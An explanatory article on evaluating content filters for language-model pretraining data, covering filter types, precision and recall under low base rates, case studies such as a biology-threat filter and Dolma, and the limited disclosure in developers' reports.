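# How to evaluate dataset content filters: accuracy, trained-model results and the examination of removed text

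## What is a dataset content filter, and how is it scored?

A dataset content filter is a rule or classifier that selects documents, sentences or tokens (words or pieces of words) to remove from a training dataset because of what they say. Developers of large language models mostly apply these filters to the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict the next token. Later training uses far less text and teaches the model to follow instructions. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the pretraining corpus, so removing a kind of text there can affect everything the model does afterwards. A filter makes billions of decisions about what to remove, too many for anyone to review, so it is hard to tell whether a given filter is any good.

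### From web crawl to training data

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reported that the archive holds over 250 billion pages. Little of the text is fit for training without processing. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the widely used C4 corpus, reported that the archive produces about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish.

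Much of the cleaning therefore doesn't depend on what a page says. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the full process for a recent corpus. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Two classifiers then labelled each remaining page, one with one of 24 topics (including "Adult Content") and the other with a quality score. The team used those labels to set how much of each kind of page went into the final mix, repeating the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. With academic PDFs, code and other sources, the mix came to 5.9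 trillion tokens.

Other teams order the steps differently. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that checks web addresses before extracting the text, because looking up an address takes very little computation. The pipeline in *Dolma* removes duplicate pages, then runs the toxicity filter, then removes duplicate paragraphs. Whatever the order, filtering comes before training, so a developer who later wants to undo a filter has to train the model again. Guardrails, the models that screen the inputs and outputs of a finished system, come much later. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audit both filters and guardrails and treat them as separate systems.

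Developers give several reasons for filtering text by content. C4's makers thought offensive language was unlikely to help with the tasks they cared about. *Dolma* aims to make toxic output less likely. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model from the start, because methods for removing knowledge after training often leave some of it behind or damage the model's other abilities.

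### The main kinds of filter

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the strategies for dealing with harmful text into eight groups. Some of these are not strictly filters; training only on trusted sources, for instance, is a way of choosing text.

The crudest filter in common use is the word blocklist. C4's makers took a ready-made list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words" and removed every page that contained any of them, whatever the rest of the page was about. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn" alongside slurs. The choice of words also determines which harm the filter targets. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over web text,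 the most common matches for C4's list were sexual, while those for a hate-speech list included "slave" and "blacks".

A URL blocklist filters pages by their address, not their text. The one in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* covers 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or adult sites, and a second rule scores each address by the words in it, weighted by severity. The team found that ready-made blocklists caught popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites, so they wrote corrections. They also blocked Wikipedia and some other good sources because they expected users to add those separately, so a page can be missing from a corpus even though nobody thought it harmful. Blocklists are old but still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, describes removing profane text with rules and word lists, and calls URL blocklists common practice.

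Toxicity classifiers use a score instead of the list. *Dolma* trained two small, fast classifiers on a public dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" text. It ran both on individual sentences and removed each sentence that scored above a set value, called the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while the same classifiers removed between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. Their scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the lower threshold removed even text that scored only slightly above 0. *Dolma* used 0.4, mainly to keep enough text.

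Topic classifiers for hazardous knowledge work the same way but detect a different kind of content. Chen and colleagues scored every document for dangerous weapons content and removed those that scored above a threshold. A toxicity classifier could miss such a document because it may be polite, accurate and well written.

All of these filters target harm of some kind, and URL blocklists also target spam and fraud, but quality classifiers instead select pages that resemble a chosen set of text. The classifier in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a collection of curated web pages from raw Common Crawl. For each page, the developers drew a random number from a skewed distribution and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus its score, rather than using a fixed threshold. High-scoring pages were therefore nearly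 always kept, along with a few low-scoring ones. *LLaMA* (2023) describes a classifier trained to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages. The developers discarded every page it did not classify as a reference.

Filtering for quality does not necessarily remove abusive text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two quality filters using GPT-3's method and measured how many sentences each kept, both overall and among those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The filter that used Wikipedia as its model of good text kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. The filter that used curated web pages kept 55% and 69.3%. Both kept flagged sentences more often than sentences in general, so the text they removed was not mainly the text that harm filters look for. The test covered only text that mentions a named person, and the flags came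 from other filters, which may themselves have been wrong.

### One document through a two-stage filter

Searching billions of pages for words takes little compute, but running a language model over them takes too much to be practical. Chen and colleagues got their best test score by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, but could not afford to scan the whole corpus with it. A common compromise is to use a blocklist to pick out suspicious pages and run a classifier only on those.

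Suppose a county health department has a page on where to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. C4's rule would remove the page because it contains the word "sex", which is on the blocklist. In the two-stage filter, the match only sends the page to a classifier for sexual content, which gives it a score of 0.31. The filter would keep the page with a threshold of 0.4 but remove it with a threshold of 0.3.

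A filter divides a corpus into a removed set, the documents it drops, and a retained set, the documents it keeps. People can study the removed set as well as the retained one, if someone has kept it. C4, for example, exists in one version with the word blocklist applied and one without, so anyone can recover what the blocklist removed by comparing them.

The classifier scores only pages that contain a word on the blocklist. A page with no listed word goes directly into the retained set, even if it is abusive. The classifier can therefore clear pages that the blocklist flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch pages that the blocklist missed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this design to filter text on biological threats.

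The term "two-stage filter" can mean that a page is removed only if both stages flag it, or if either one does. With the same word list and classifier, the second arrangement removes more pages. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used the second arrangement in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They removed every page that contained a listed word, then scored the rest. They wrote short "trigger phrases" typical of racist or jingoistic rhetoric and used a language model to compute how probable each phrase would be as a continuation of the page. If any phrase was probable enough, they removed the page. The scoring step catches abuse that uses no listed word, but if the health department's page contained a listed word, it would be removed without being scored.

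### Four outcomes and four scores

Scoring a filter requires a test set in which each document is labelled as target content (the material the filter's makers want to remove) or not. Researchers get these labels in different ways. Ngo and colleagues had eleven people in their organisation read documents and mark each as harmful, expository (such as an encyclopedia entry on the history of racism), counterspeech or harmless. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and took the labels from the instructions. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter and labelled text from books, Wikipedia or curated web pages as high quality and Common Crawl text as low quality. The accuracy it reports, 91.7% on about 105,000 documents, therefore measures how often the classifier picked the right source.

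Once the documents have labels, each filter decision has one of four outcomes. The table shows them for an invented test set of 100 documents, 10 of which are target content. The filter removes 12 documents.

| | Target content | Not target content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed set** | Correct removal (true positive, TP): 8 | Wrong removal (false positive, FP): 4 | 12 |
| **Retained set** | Miss (false negative, FN): 2 | Correct retention (true negative, TN): 86 | 88 |
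| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all keep-or-remove decisions that match the labels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN} = \frac{8 + 86}{100} = 94\%$$

Precision is the share of removed items that are target content:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 66.7\%$$

Recall is the share of target content that the filter removes:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

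F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{16}{22} \approx 72.7\%$$

On the same set of decisions, the filter is 94% accurate, but a third of what it removes should have been kept. The figures differ because accuracy includes the 86 documents that the filter correctly left alone, while the other three formulas do not. The number of these documents depends on the base rate, which is the share of target content in the data before filtering.

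Precision also takes less labeling to measure than recall. It requires labels only for the 12 documents the filter removed, while recall also requires finding the documents it missed among the 88 it kept.

All four numbers depend on the classifier's threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter removes 20 documents, 9 of which are target content, recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 45%, accuracy to 88% and F1 to 60%. A word blocklist has no threshold to adjust because it returns only a yes or a no, as Stranisci and colleagues note of the lists in their audit. Its makers can change the results only by changing the words or requiring more than one match.

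### Three kinds of evidence

Scores on a labelled test set show how often the filter's decisions match the labels already assigned to the documents. In a trained-model evaluation, the developer trains a model on the retained set, and usually an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, to find out how filtering affected the model's abilities and behaviour. Examining the removed set shows what text the filter discarded and whom or what that text concerned. A systematic examination of this kind is called a removal audit.

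One study can use all three methods. To evaluate their weapons filter, Chen and colleagues computed F1 on the synthetic documents (0.94 for the classifier they chose), pretrained pairs of models with and without filtering, and read samples of what the classifier had flagged.

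## Do developers look at what their filters remove?

Some developers examine the text their filters remove, but few publish what they find, and many publish almost nothing about their filters. The broadest evidence is Stranisci and Hardmeier's January 2026 survey of 55 technical reports. It covers only what developers disclose, so it could miss teams that read removed text without writing about it. But a report that doesn't describe a filter can't describe what the filter removed either, so the survey gives a fair idea of how much of this work outsiders can see.

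### What 55 technical reports disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier found their reports through six leaderboards. They took every system above the baseline on SuperGLUE and the top 50 on SQuAD, two older tests of language understanding. For newer models, they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. They also took every model on two safety leaderboards. This gave them 47 reports, and they added eight papers cited in the passages on filtering, for a total of 55. In each one, they checked how the developers described their training data, filters and treatment of harmful or biased text.

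This selection favours successful models, and the newest in the pool, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon's Nova, date from late 2024. The survey also defines harm as harm to groups vulnerable to discrimination, so it excludes filters for weapons knowledge.

The table below counts the entries under each of the eight strategies. It covers 37 different models and datasets, five of which appear in two rows. The survey mostly lists only the latest member of each model family.

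| Strategy | What the developers do | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | 7 |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | 5 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from a chosen set of good text | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a trained classifier scores as harmful | 4 |
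| Rule-based | Drop text that matches a word list or another simple rule | 3 |
| URL blocklist | Drop pages from listed websites | 1 |
| Human in the loop | Have people help build the dataset, for instance by listing websites worth crawling | 3 |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own policy on harmful text | 4 |
| Not mentioned | | 10 |

The last row, which includes Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2 and Mixtral, slightly overstates how many developers were silent. Two of its ten models, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other teams' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter. The "safety policy" row is hardly more informative. Google's Gemini team wrote only that it filtered harmful content according to its policies. Meta's Llama 3 team, in the same row, detected toxic text but did not remove it, and used the information at a later stage.

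Stranisci and Hardmeier also marked whether each developer had released its filtering scripts and data fully, partly or not at all. They concluded that most models come without the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. By their account, the makers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in the training data. A 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues then prompted developers to filter for harm and publish their methods, and more recent developers have gone back to keeping them private. This chronology doesn't quite fit, because their example of the open period, C4, is two years older than the critique.

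The decline in detail is easier to see in the text of the reports. Researchers had introduced standard forms for describing datasets and models, called datasheets and model cards, and some developers filled them in thoroughly. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports keep the forms but give very generic descriptions. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". A reader can't tell from this what counted as harmful, how much text the filters removed, or how much of it they removed by mistake.

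Stranisci and Hardmeier call this trend disengagement, and think developers lost interest in filtering pretraining data as they turned to safety measures applied after training. They may be right, but the survey would show the same trend if companies filtered more carefully every year and published less. A survey of model reports will also miss work that a company publishes separately. Anthropic is in the "not mentioned" row because of a document from 2023, but two years later Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their detailed study of a weapons filter.

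The newest reports don't seem to have reversed the trend, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a long safety report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review, says of the card's training summary only that it has no meaningful differences from earlier versions. This is one reader's judgement of the whole summary, not of filters specifically, but a new account of what the filters removed would have been a meaningful difference.

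### Scores and counts

Developers who report on a filter's performance may give a test score, a count of what each filter removed, or a description of some removed documents, all of which are less thorough than a systematic audit.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of a test score. The team built an Arabic corpus from Common Crawl and trained three classifiers to separate good pages from poor ones. These classifiers filter for quality, but the same check would also suit harm filters. Human annotators labelled 100 pages as high or low quality, and the majority decided each label. Half the pages came from Common Crawl's ready-made text files and half from text the team extracted from the raw pages.

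Two of the classifiers reached 94% and 92% accuracy on the ready-made half, but both had an F1 of zero because neither correctly identified a single high-quality page. The third reached 92% accuracy and an F1 of almost 92% on the extracted half. Its accuracy was measured on 50 pages, so each page changes the score by two percentage points. The team used this classifier to produce one version of the corpus, which contains 170.6 billion words.

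AlOtaibi and colleagues accept that filtering discards some useful text, which they call unavoidable at the scale of hundreds of billions of tokens. They judge the net effect strongly positive because filtering removes far more poor text than good, and they support that judgement mainly with the scores of models trained on the data. But when they added the later half of their basic quality rules, average accuracy on ten Arabic tests fell from 34.00% to 33.65%, and they left the drop for future work. The drop may be chance, since models trained on different samples of their final corpus varied by about as much. Still, reading a few hundred of the pages that those rules removed would have been an easy way to check whether the rules were discarding good text.

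The labels in a test like this can also come from another filter. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes a toxicity classifier built to reproduce the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. Its developers compared the two on 50,000 web documents and found a correlation of 0.8. This is good evidence that the classifier reproduces Perspective's scores, but weaker evidence that it removes the right documents, because even a perfect copy would repeat Perspective's mistakes.

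Counting removed documents doesn't require labels. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many documents and tokens each step of its pipeline removed from 10,000 Common Crawl archive files. The counts add up to a starting total of about 235 million documents. The language filter moved 156 million of these to a separate collection, and a set of rules against repetitive text removed another 14.9 million. The lists of blocked domains and suspicious words in web addresses, which target adult sites, removed 15,341. About 38 million documents remained at the end.

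Those numbers are useful for deciding what to check. The address lists removed only about one page in 15,000, so they may have missed many adult pages. The count doesn't show how many they missed, or whether the 15,341 pages they removed were adult pages.

Gowtham and colleagues also used counts to decide whether to keep a content filter. An earlier version of their pipeline included C4's word blocklist and yielded 21.0 billion tokens after deduplication. When they dropped the list and added six rules for deleting unwanted lines within a page, the yield rose to 27.2 billion. Since the new rules only delete text, the gain presumably came from pages that the blocklist had been removing. Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and common sense also rose, from 44.68 to 45.45.

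They explain that the line rules now deal with the kinds of noise the blocklist used to catch. But the rules they list target things like cookie banners, menus, dates and requests to subscribe, and none of them targets sexual or abusive words. None of the nine tests measures whether a model produces such language, either. Dropping such a crude blocklist may well have been a good decision, but the token counts and test scores don't show how much of the 6.2 billion tokens was pornography and how much was the sort of health page the list removes by mistake.

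Comparing what different filters remove can reveal more than the totals. The *Dolma* team was surprised to find that its quality filters, content filters and duplicate removal overlapped very little in what they removed, so together they cut the corpus much more than any one of them did alone. The team decided to start future versions with more raw text so that it could use stricter thresholds.

### The documents a biology filter removed

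O'Brien and colleagues published an appendix on the documents that their filter removed. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge about biological threats, meaning dual-use biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone building a weapon would need. The appendix covers the last phase of training, which used 50 billion tokens with an extra share of scientific and instructional text. They filtered this data in two ways. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178, which came to 9.36% of all documents. The weak filter ran a classifier on those documents before deciding which to remove, and removed 4.96% of all documents.

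O'Brien and colleagues had already tested the blocklist on labelled documents. It caught 98% of the target content in both test sets. Its precision was 58% on a set of scientific papers and 44% on a set that also contained ordinary web documents, so more than half of its flags in the second set were wrong. These errors may come from the choice of terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target topics. A random sample printed in the paper includes "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells".

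The developers did not measure how well either filter performed on the training data, citing the difficulty of labelling so much text. They argued that recall must be high enough because the trained models did so badly on questions about the target topics. To get an idea of the errors, they read several randomly chosen removed documents from each source.

Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology, which is roughly what the filter was meant to remove. Among the removed web pages and Wikipedia articles, O'Brien and colleagues found that texts about COVID-19 were a common source of errors, particularly non-technical ones about its economic and social effects. They judged that most of the removed posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were likely errors. In a collection of instruction-following tasks, they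 suspected that the many translation exercises had been removed by mistake, because the classifier was trained only on English text.

The appendix reproduces twelve documents that the weak filter removed, two from each of six sources. Four of them have nothing to do with the biology of dangerous pathogens: a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the organisers called off after the first day because of the pandemic, a programmer's question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises that mentions drought monitoring. Twelve documents are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a classifier meant to keep unrelated documents like these four in the dataset failed to keep any of them.

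A likely cause is the classifier's low threshold, which the paper reports elsewhere. The weak filter removed any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the team preferred removing too much to letting target content through. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with 4.96% for the weak filter. More than half of the documents the weak filter removed in that phase therefore scored below 0.5.

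O'Brien and colleagues are frank about all this. They describe the appendix as a modest qualitative study and write that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They did not put a number on the rate, although their paper contains the figures for a rough one. To train the classifier, they had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Since the strong filter removes everything the blocklist flags, these documents are a sample of its removed set. Llama labelled 8,538 of them as target content and 66,327 as something else, which gives a precision of

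$$\frac{8{,}538}{8{,}538 + 66{,}327} \approx 11.4\%$$

On that estimate, nearly nine in ten of the web documents that the strong filter removed should have been kept. The figure applies only to web text, where target content is rarer than among scientific papers. It also depends on Llama's judgement, and O'Brien and colleagues don't say how they chose the 75,000 documents. Even so, the share of correct removals, just over one in ten, is much lower than the 44% and 58% from the test sets, where more than a third of the documents were target content.

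This makes the difficulty of labelling a less convincing reason than it first seems. Labelling is a real obstacle to measuring recall, but measuring precision requires labels only for removed documents, and the team had already collected such labels. The team reports that the Llama labelling took about 0.14% as much computation as training one model. A better reason is that a language model's labels aren't reliable enough to publish as an error rate, and few experts can recognise dual-use virology. Even so, a non-expert can tell that a document about a basketball tournament was removed by mistake.

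### Audits, and the reasons for saying little

Outside researchers have done much of the auditing of removed text. For example, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined C4, and Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters after their survey to find out which groups of people each one affected most.

They single out *Dolma* as an exception among developers because its team checked its toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. A classifier that mistakes ordinary sentences in a dialect for abuse will remove the writing of people who use that dialect. This kind of check can reveal the problem before the filter runs, and it needs only text whose dialect is known. However, it doesn't show how much text in each dialect the filter later removed from the corpus, because it tests only the classifier.

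Developers who explain why they haven't examined more mostly cite scale. *Dolma* lists as a limitation that nobody can fully inspect a corpus of its size, and says its team therefore can't fully describe the harms of including or excluding particular content. Scale does prevent developers from reading everything, but they can still read a sample, and the same team names tools that help people search parts of a corpus.

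Copyright is a more serious obstacle to releasing the removed text itself. The *Dolma* team describes the law on training with copyrighted work as largely unsettled, and notes that many models are trained on material that others can't acquire or redistribute. A developer who released the removed text would be republishing other people's pages, but the *Dolma* team already did that when it released the text it kept.

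Some removed text is also dangerous to release. An accurate weapons filter would gather in one place the documents an attacker wants. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of biology papers as labelled examples. The researchers who assembled that set share its sensitive papers only with people who register, and have not released their own blocklist. The text a toxicity filter removes is less dangerous, but few organisations would want to host a large collection of abuse and pornography.

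Developers presumably also have a commercial reason to keep their filters secret. AlOtaibi and colleagues argue that selecting data carefully improves a model more than adding data does, and if they are right, a good filter gives a developer an advantage over competitors.

These are reasons to withhold the text or the recipe, but much weaker reasons to withhold an error rate, a breakdown by topic or a description of typical mistakes, none of which would expose a copyrighted page or a dangerous protocol. O'Brien and colleagues clearly showed their filter's faults with short descriptions and a dozen mostly innocuous documents.

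Developers' secrecy about how they filter data also limits what outsiders can learn. Stranisci and Hardmeier could reproduce and test only three of the eight strategies they found. For two of the toxicity classifiers, they had to choose a threshold themselves and took 0.8 from earlier research. A developer who used the same classifier at 0.5 would have removed more text, and possibly text about different people, so readers can't tell from these results what any particular company removed from its own data.

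## What can an accuracy figure hide?

When target content is rare, a filter can be 95% accurate even if more than nine in ten of the documents it removes should have stayed. Suppose 5,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000, or 0.5%, are target content. A filter removes 98% of the target content, which is excellent recall, and wrongly removes 5% of everything else.

| | Target content | Not target content | Total |
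|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed set** | 4,900 | 49,750 | 54,650 |
| **Retained set** | 100 | 945,250 | 945,350 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter makes the right decision on 950,150 documents, so its accuracy is 95.0%. Of the 54,650 documents it removes, 4,900 are target documents, so its precision is about 9.0%. The filter is almost 20 times as likely to remove a target document as any other, but the corpus has 199 other documents for every target document, so it makes about ten wrong removals for each correct one.

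A filter that removed nothing would be wrong only about the 5,000 target documents, so its accuracy would be 99.5%. If accuracy were the only measure, removing nothing would be the best choice here. Ling and Sheng (2008) write in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that when one class is rare and accuracy is the only goal, labelling everything as the common class is often the right thing to do.

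### How precision depends on the base rate

A filter's wrong-removal rate, which statisticians call the false-positive rate, is the share of non-target documents that it removes. It is easy to confuse with the share of removed documents that are non-target. In the example, the first is 5% and the second is 91%.

Precision follows from the recall $r$, the wrong-removal rate $w$ and the base rate $b$:

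$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + w\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.98 \times 0.005}{0.98 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 9.0\%$$

*PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduced a dataset for detecting phishing websites, gives this formula and notes that precision always falls as the base rate falls if the other two quantities stay the same. The table shows how far it falls for the example filter.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Accuracy of removing nothing |
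|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 68.5% | 80.7% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 95.0% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.05% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 99.95% |

Accuracy barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while precision drops from 95% to 1%. A developer who tested this filter on a set that was half target content would see high scores in every column, all correct for that set. To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 0.5%, the filter would need a wrong-removal rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of its actual rate.

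In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured a drop of this kind in financial data. Their detector looked for economic announcements by scanning futures prices for sudden moves, and they had official records of when the announcements happened. In three pools of candidate times, announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the pool, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3% respectively. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, whereas averaging the precision from the first two would have predicted about 95.5%.

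The perfect score is the least informative of the three because every candidate in that pool was a real announcement, so the detector could not make a false detection. Its false-positive rate was actually about 36%. A filter test made up mostly of target content has the same weakness.

### When the test set does not resemble the corpus

A developer can measure recall and the wrong-removal rate on a test set, then use the formula to calculate precision for a corpus with a different base rate. This works only if both rates are the same in the corpus as on the test set. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the assumption needed for this kind of adjustment, which is that the mix of documents within each class stays the same even if the proportion of target content changes.

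Test sets for filters often break this assumption. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about five target documents, far too few to measure recall. Developers therefore collect target documents from elsewhere, and often choose other documents that are difficult to classify.

O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested their biology blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contained only scientific papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The non-target papers were mostly about general biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with the target topics. The second, mixed set also included web documents that Llama had labelled.

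The paper gives recall, precision and accuracy for both sets but no wrong-removal rate. That rate is a new calculation from the published scores. On the mixed set, recall was 98.21%, so for every 100 target documents the blocklist removed 98.2 and missed 1.8. Precision was 44.02%, so it removed 223.1 documents in all, 124.9 of them wrongly. That makes 126.7 errors. Accuracy was 54.73%, so errors were 45.27% of all decisions, and the set must have held 279.8 documents for every 100 target ones. The wrong-removal rate is therefore

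$$\frac{124.9}{279.8 - 100} \approx 69\%$$

The same steps give about 54% for the papers. They also imply that target content made up 43% of the papers-only set and 36% of the mixed set, which agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' published document counts.

A blocklist with a wrong-removal rate of 69% would remove about 69% of a corpus in which target content was rare. When the team ran this blocklist on the pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of the documents, so its wrong-removal rate there can't have been higher than that, even if every flag was a mistake.

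The test rates are so high because the team took all the web documents in the mixed set from pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Llama judged 6,637 of those in the test split not to be target content, so the blocklist was bound to get every one of them wrong. This matches the published scores, which show about 6,640 more wrong removals on the mixed set than on the papers.

The selection also inflates the blocklist's measured recall. The mixed set contains 1,027 web documents that are target content, and the blocklist caught all of them because only web pages it had flagged could enter the set. The 98% recall is therefore informative only about the papers and their rewritten versions. Llama extracted the blocklist's terms from the same collection of papers, though the team kept the test papers separate. It is unknown how much target content the blocklist misses in forum posts or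 news articles.

The table compares the test results with a rough estimate for the pretraining corpus. The estimate is based on the 8.42% figure, Llama's classification of about 11.4% of the flagged web documents as target content, and the assumption that recall was also 98% in the corpus.

| | Papers only | Papers and flagged web pages | Pretraining corpus (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 36% | 1% |
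| Recall | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98% (assumed) |
| Wrong-removal rate | 54% | 69% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 58.3% | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 54.7% | 92.5% |

The mixed set understates the blocklist's accuracy and overstates its precision. Accuracy on the set is little better than a coin toss, but the blocklist probably classifies more than nine in ten documents in the corpus correctly. The precision figure is about four times too high. The corpus has about 410 million documents, so if the estimate is right, the blocklist wrongly flagged roughly 30 million of them.

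The developers should still use flagged documents, like those in the mixed set, to test the classifier in their two-stage filter, because those are the only documents it scores. But they can't use the same documents to judge the blocklist.

### What F1 assumes about the two errors

F1 avoids the most obvious problem with accuracy, since a filter that removes nothing has an F1 of zero. In the worked case, F1 is 16%, which would alert any developer who measured it on a representative sample. But F1 combines misses and wrong removals into one number, and any way of combining them implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

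That judgement follows from the definition. The denominator of F1, $2TP + FP + FN$, equals the number of removed documents plus the number of target documents. Suppose a developer considers removing one more document, which has probability $p$ of being target content. The removal adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1, or

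$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The threshold that gives a filter its highest possible F1 is half that F1. If a developer tunes for F1 and the highest possible value is 0.78, the filter removes documents that are at least 39% likely to be target content.

To see whether 39% is a sensible place to stop, compare it with a threshold based on costs. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of letting a target document through and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the cost of removing a document that should have stayed. Keeping a document has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$, and removing it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{wrong}}$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

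$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan derives this rule, as do Ling and Sheng. It depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so a developer only needs to decide how many wrong removals are as bad as one miss.

The health department's page on testing scored 0.31 for sexual content. Assuming for now that the score is a true probability, the threshold is 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad as a wrong removal, and the page stays. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/4 and the filter should remove the page, because keeping it has an expected loss of 0.93 and removing it only 0.69. A developer who applies this rule correctly can therefore still remove a useful page.

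If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and minimising harm is the same as maximising accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that the two errors are rarely equally harmful in practice. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that at two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers and appeared in more than half of the relevant papers.

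Using the F1 threshold of 0.39 means treating a miss as about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong removal. If the classifier were worse and its best F1 were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.25 and a miss would count as three times as bad, even though the harm would be the same. A developer who maximises F1 therefore lets the classifier's quality determine how the two kinds of error are weighted.

In the worked case, the filter prevents 4,900 misses but makes 49,750 wrong removals. Running it is better than removing nothing only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a wrong removal. That would be hard to defend for a mildly rude web page, but missing a protocol that makes a virus more transmissible may be far more than ten times as bad.

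The cost rule requires scores that are true probabilities, and classifier scores often aren't. Developers commonly train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of target and other documents, so that it sees enough of both. Its scores are then probabilities for a corpus in which half of the documents are target content. Elkan shows how to correct them for a different base rate. In a corpus where target content makes up 0.5%, a document that such a classifier scores at 0.9 has only about a 4% chance of being target content. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.5, thinking that this treats both errors equally, will remove many documents that are very unlikely to be target content.

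O'Brien and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the data in the last phase of training, so we can infer little from it about how they weighed misses against wrong removals. If the threshold were read as a probability, it would imply that a miss was about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal.

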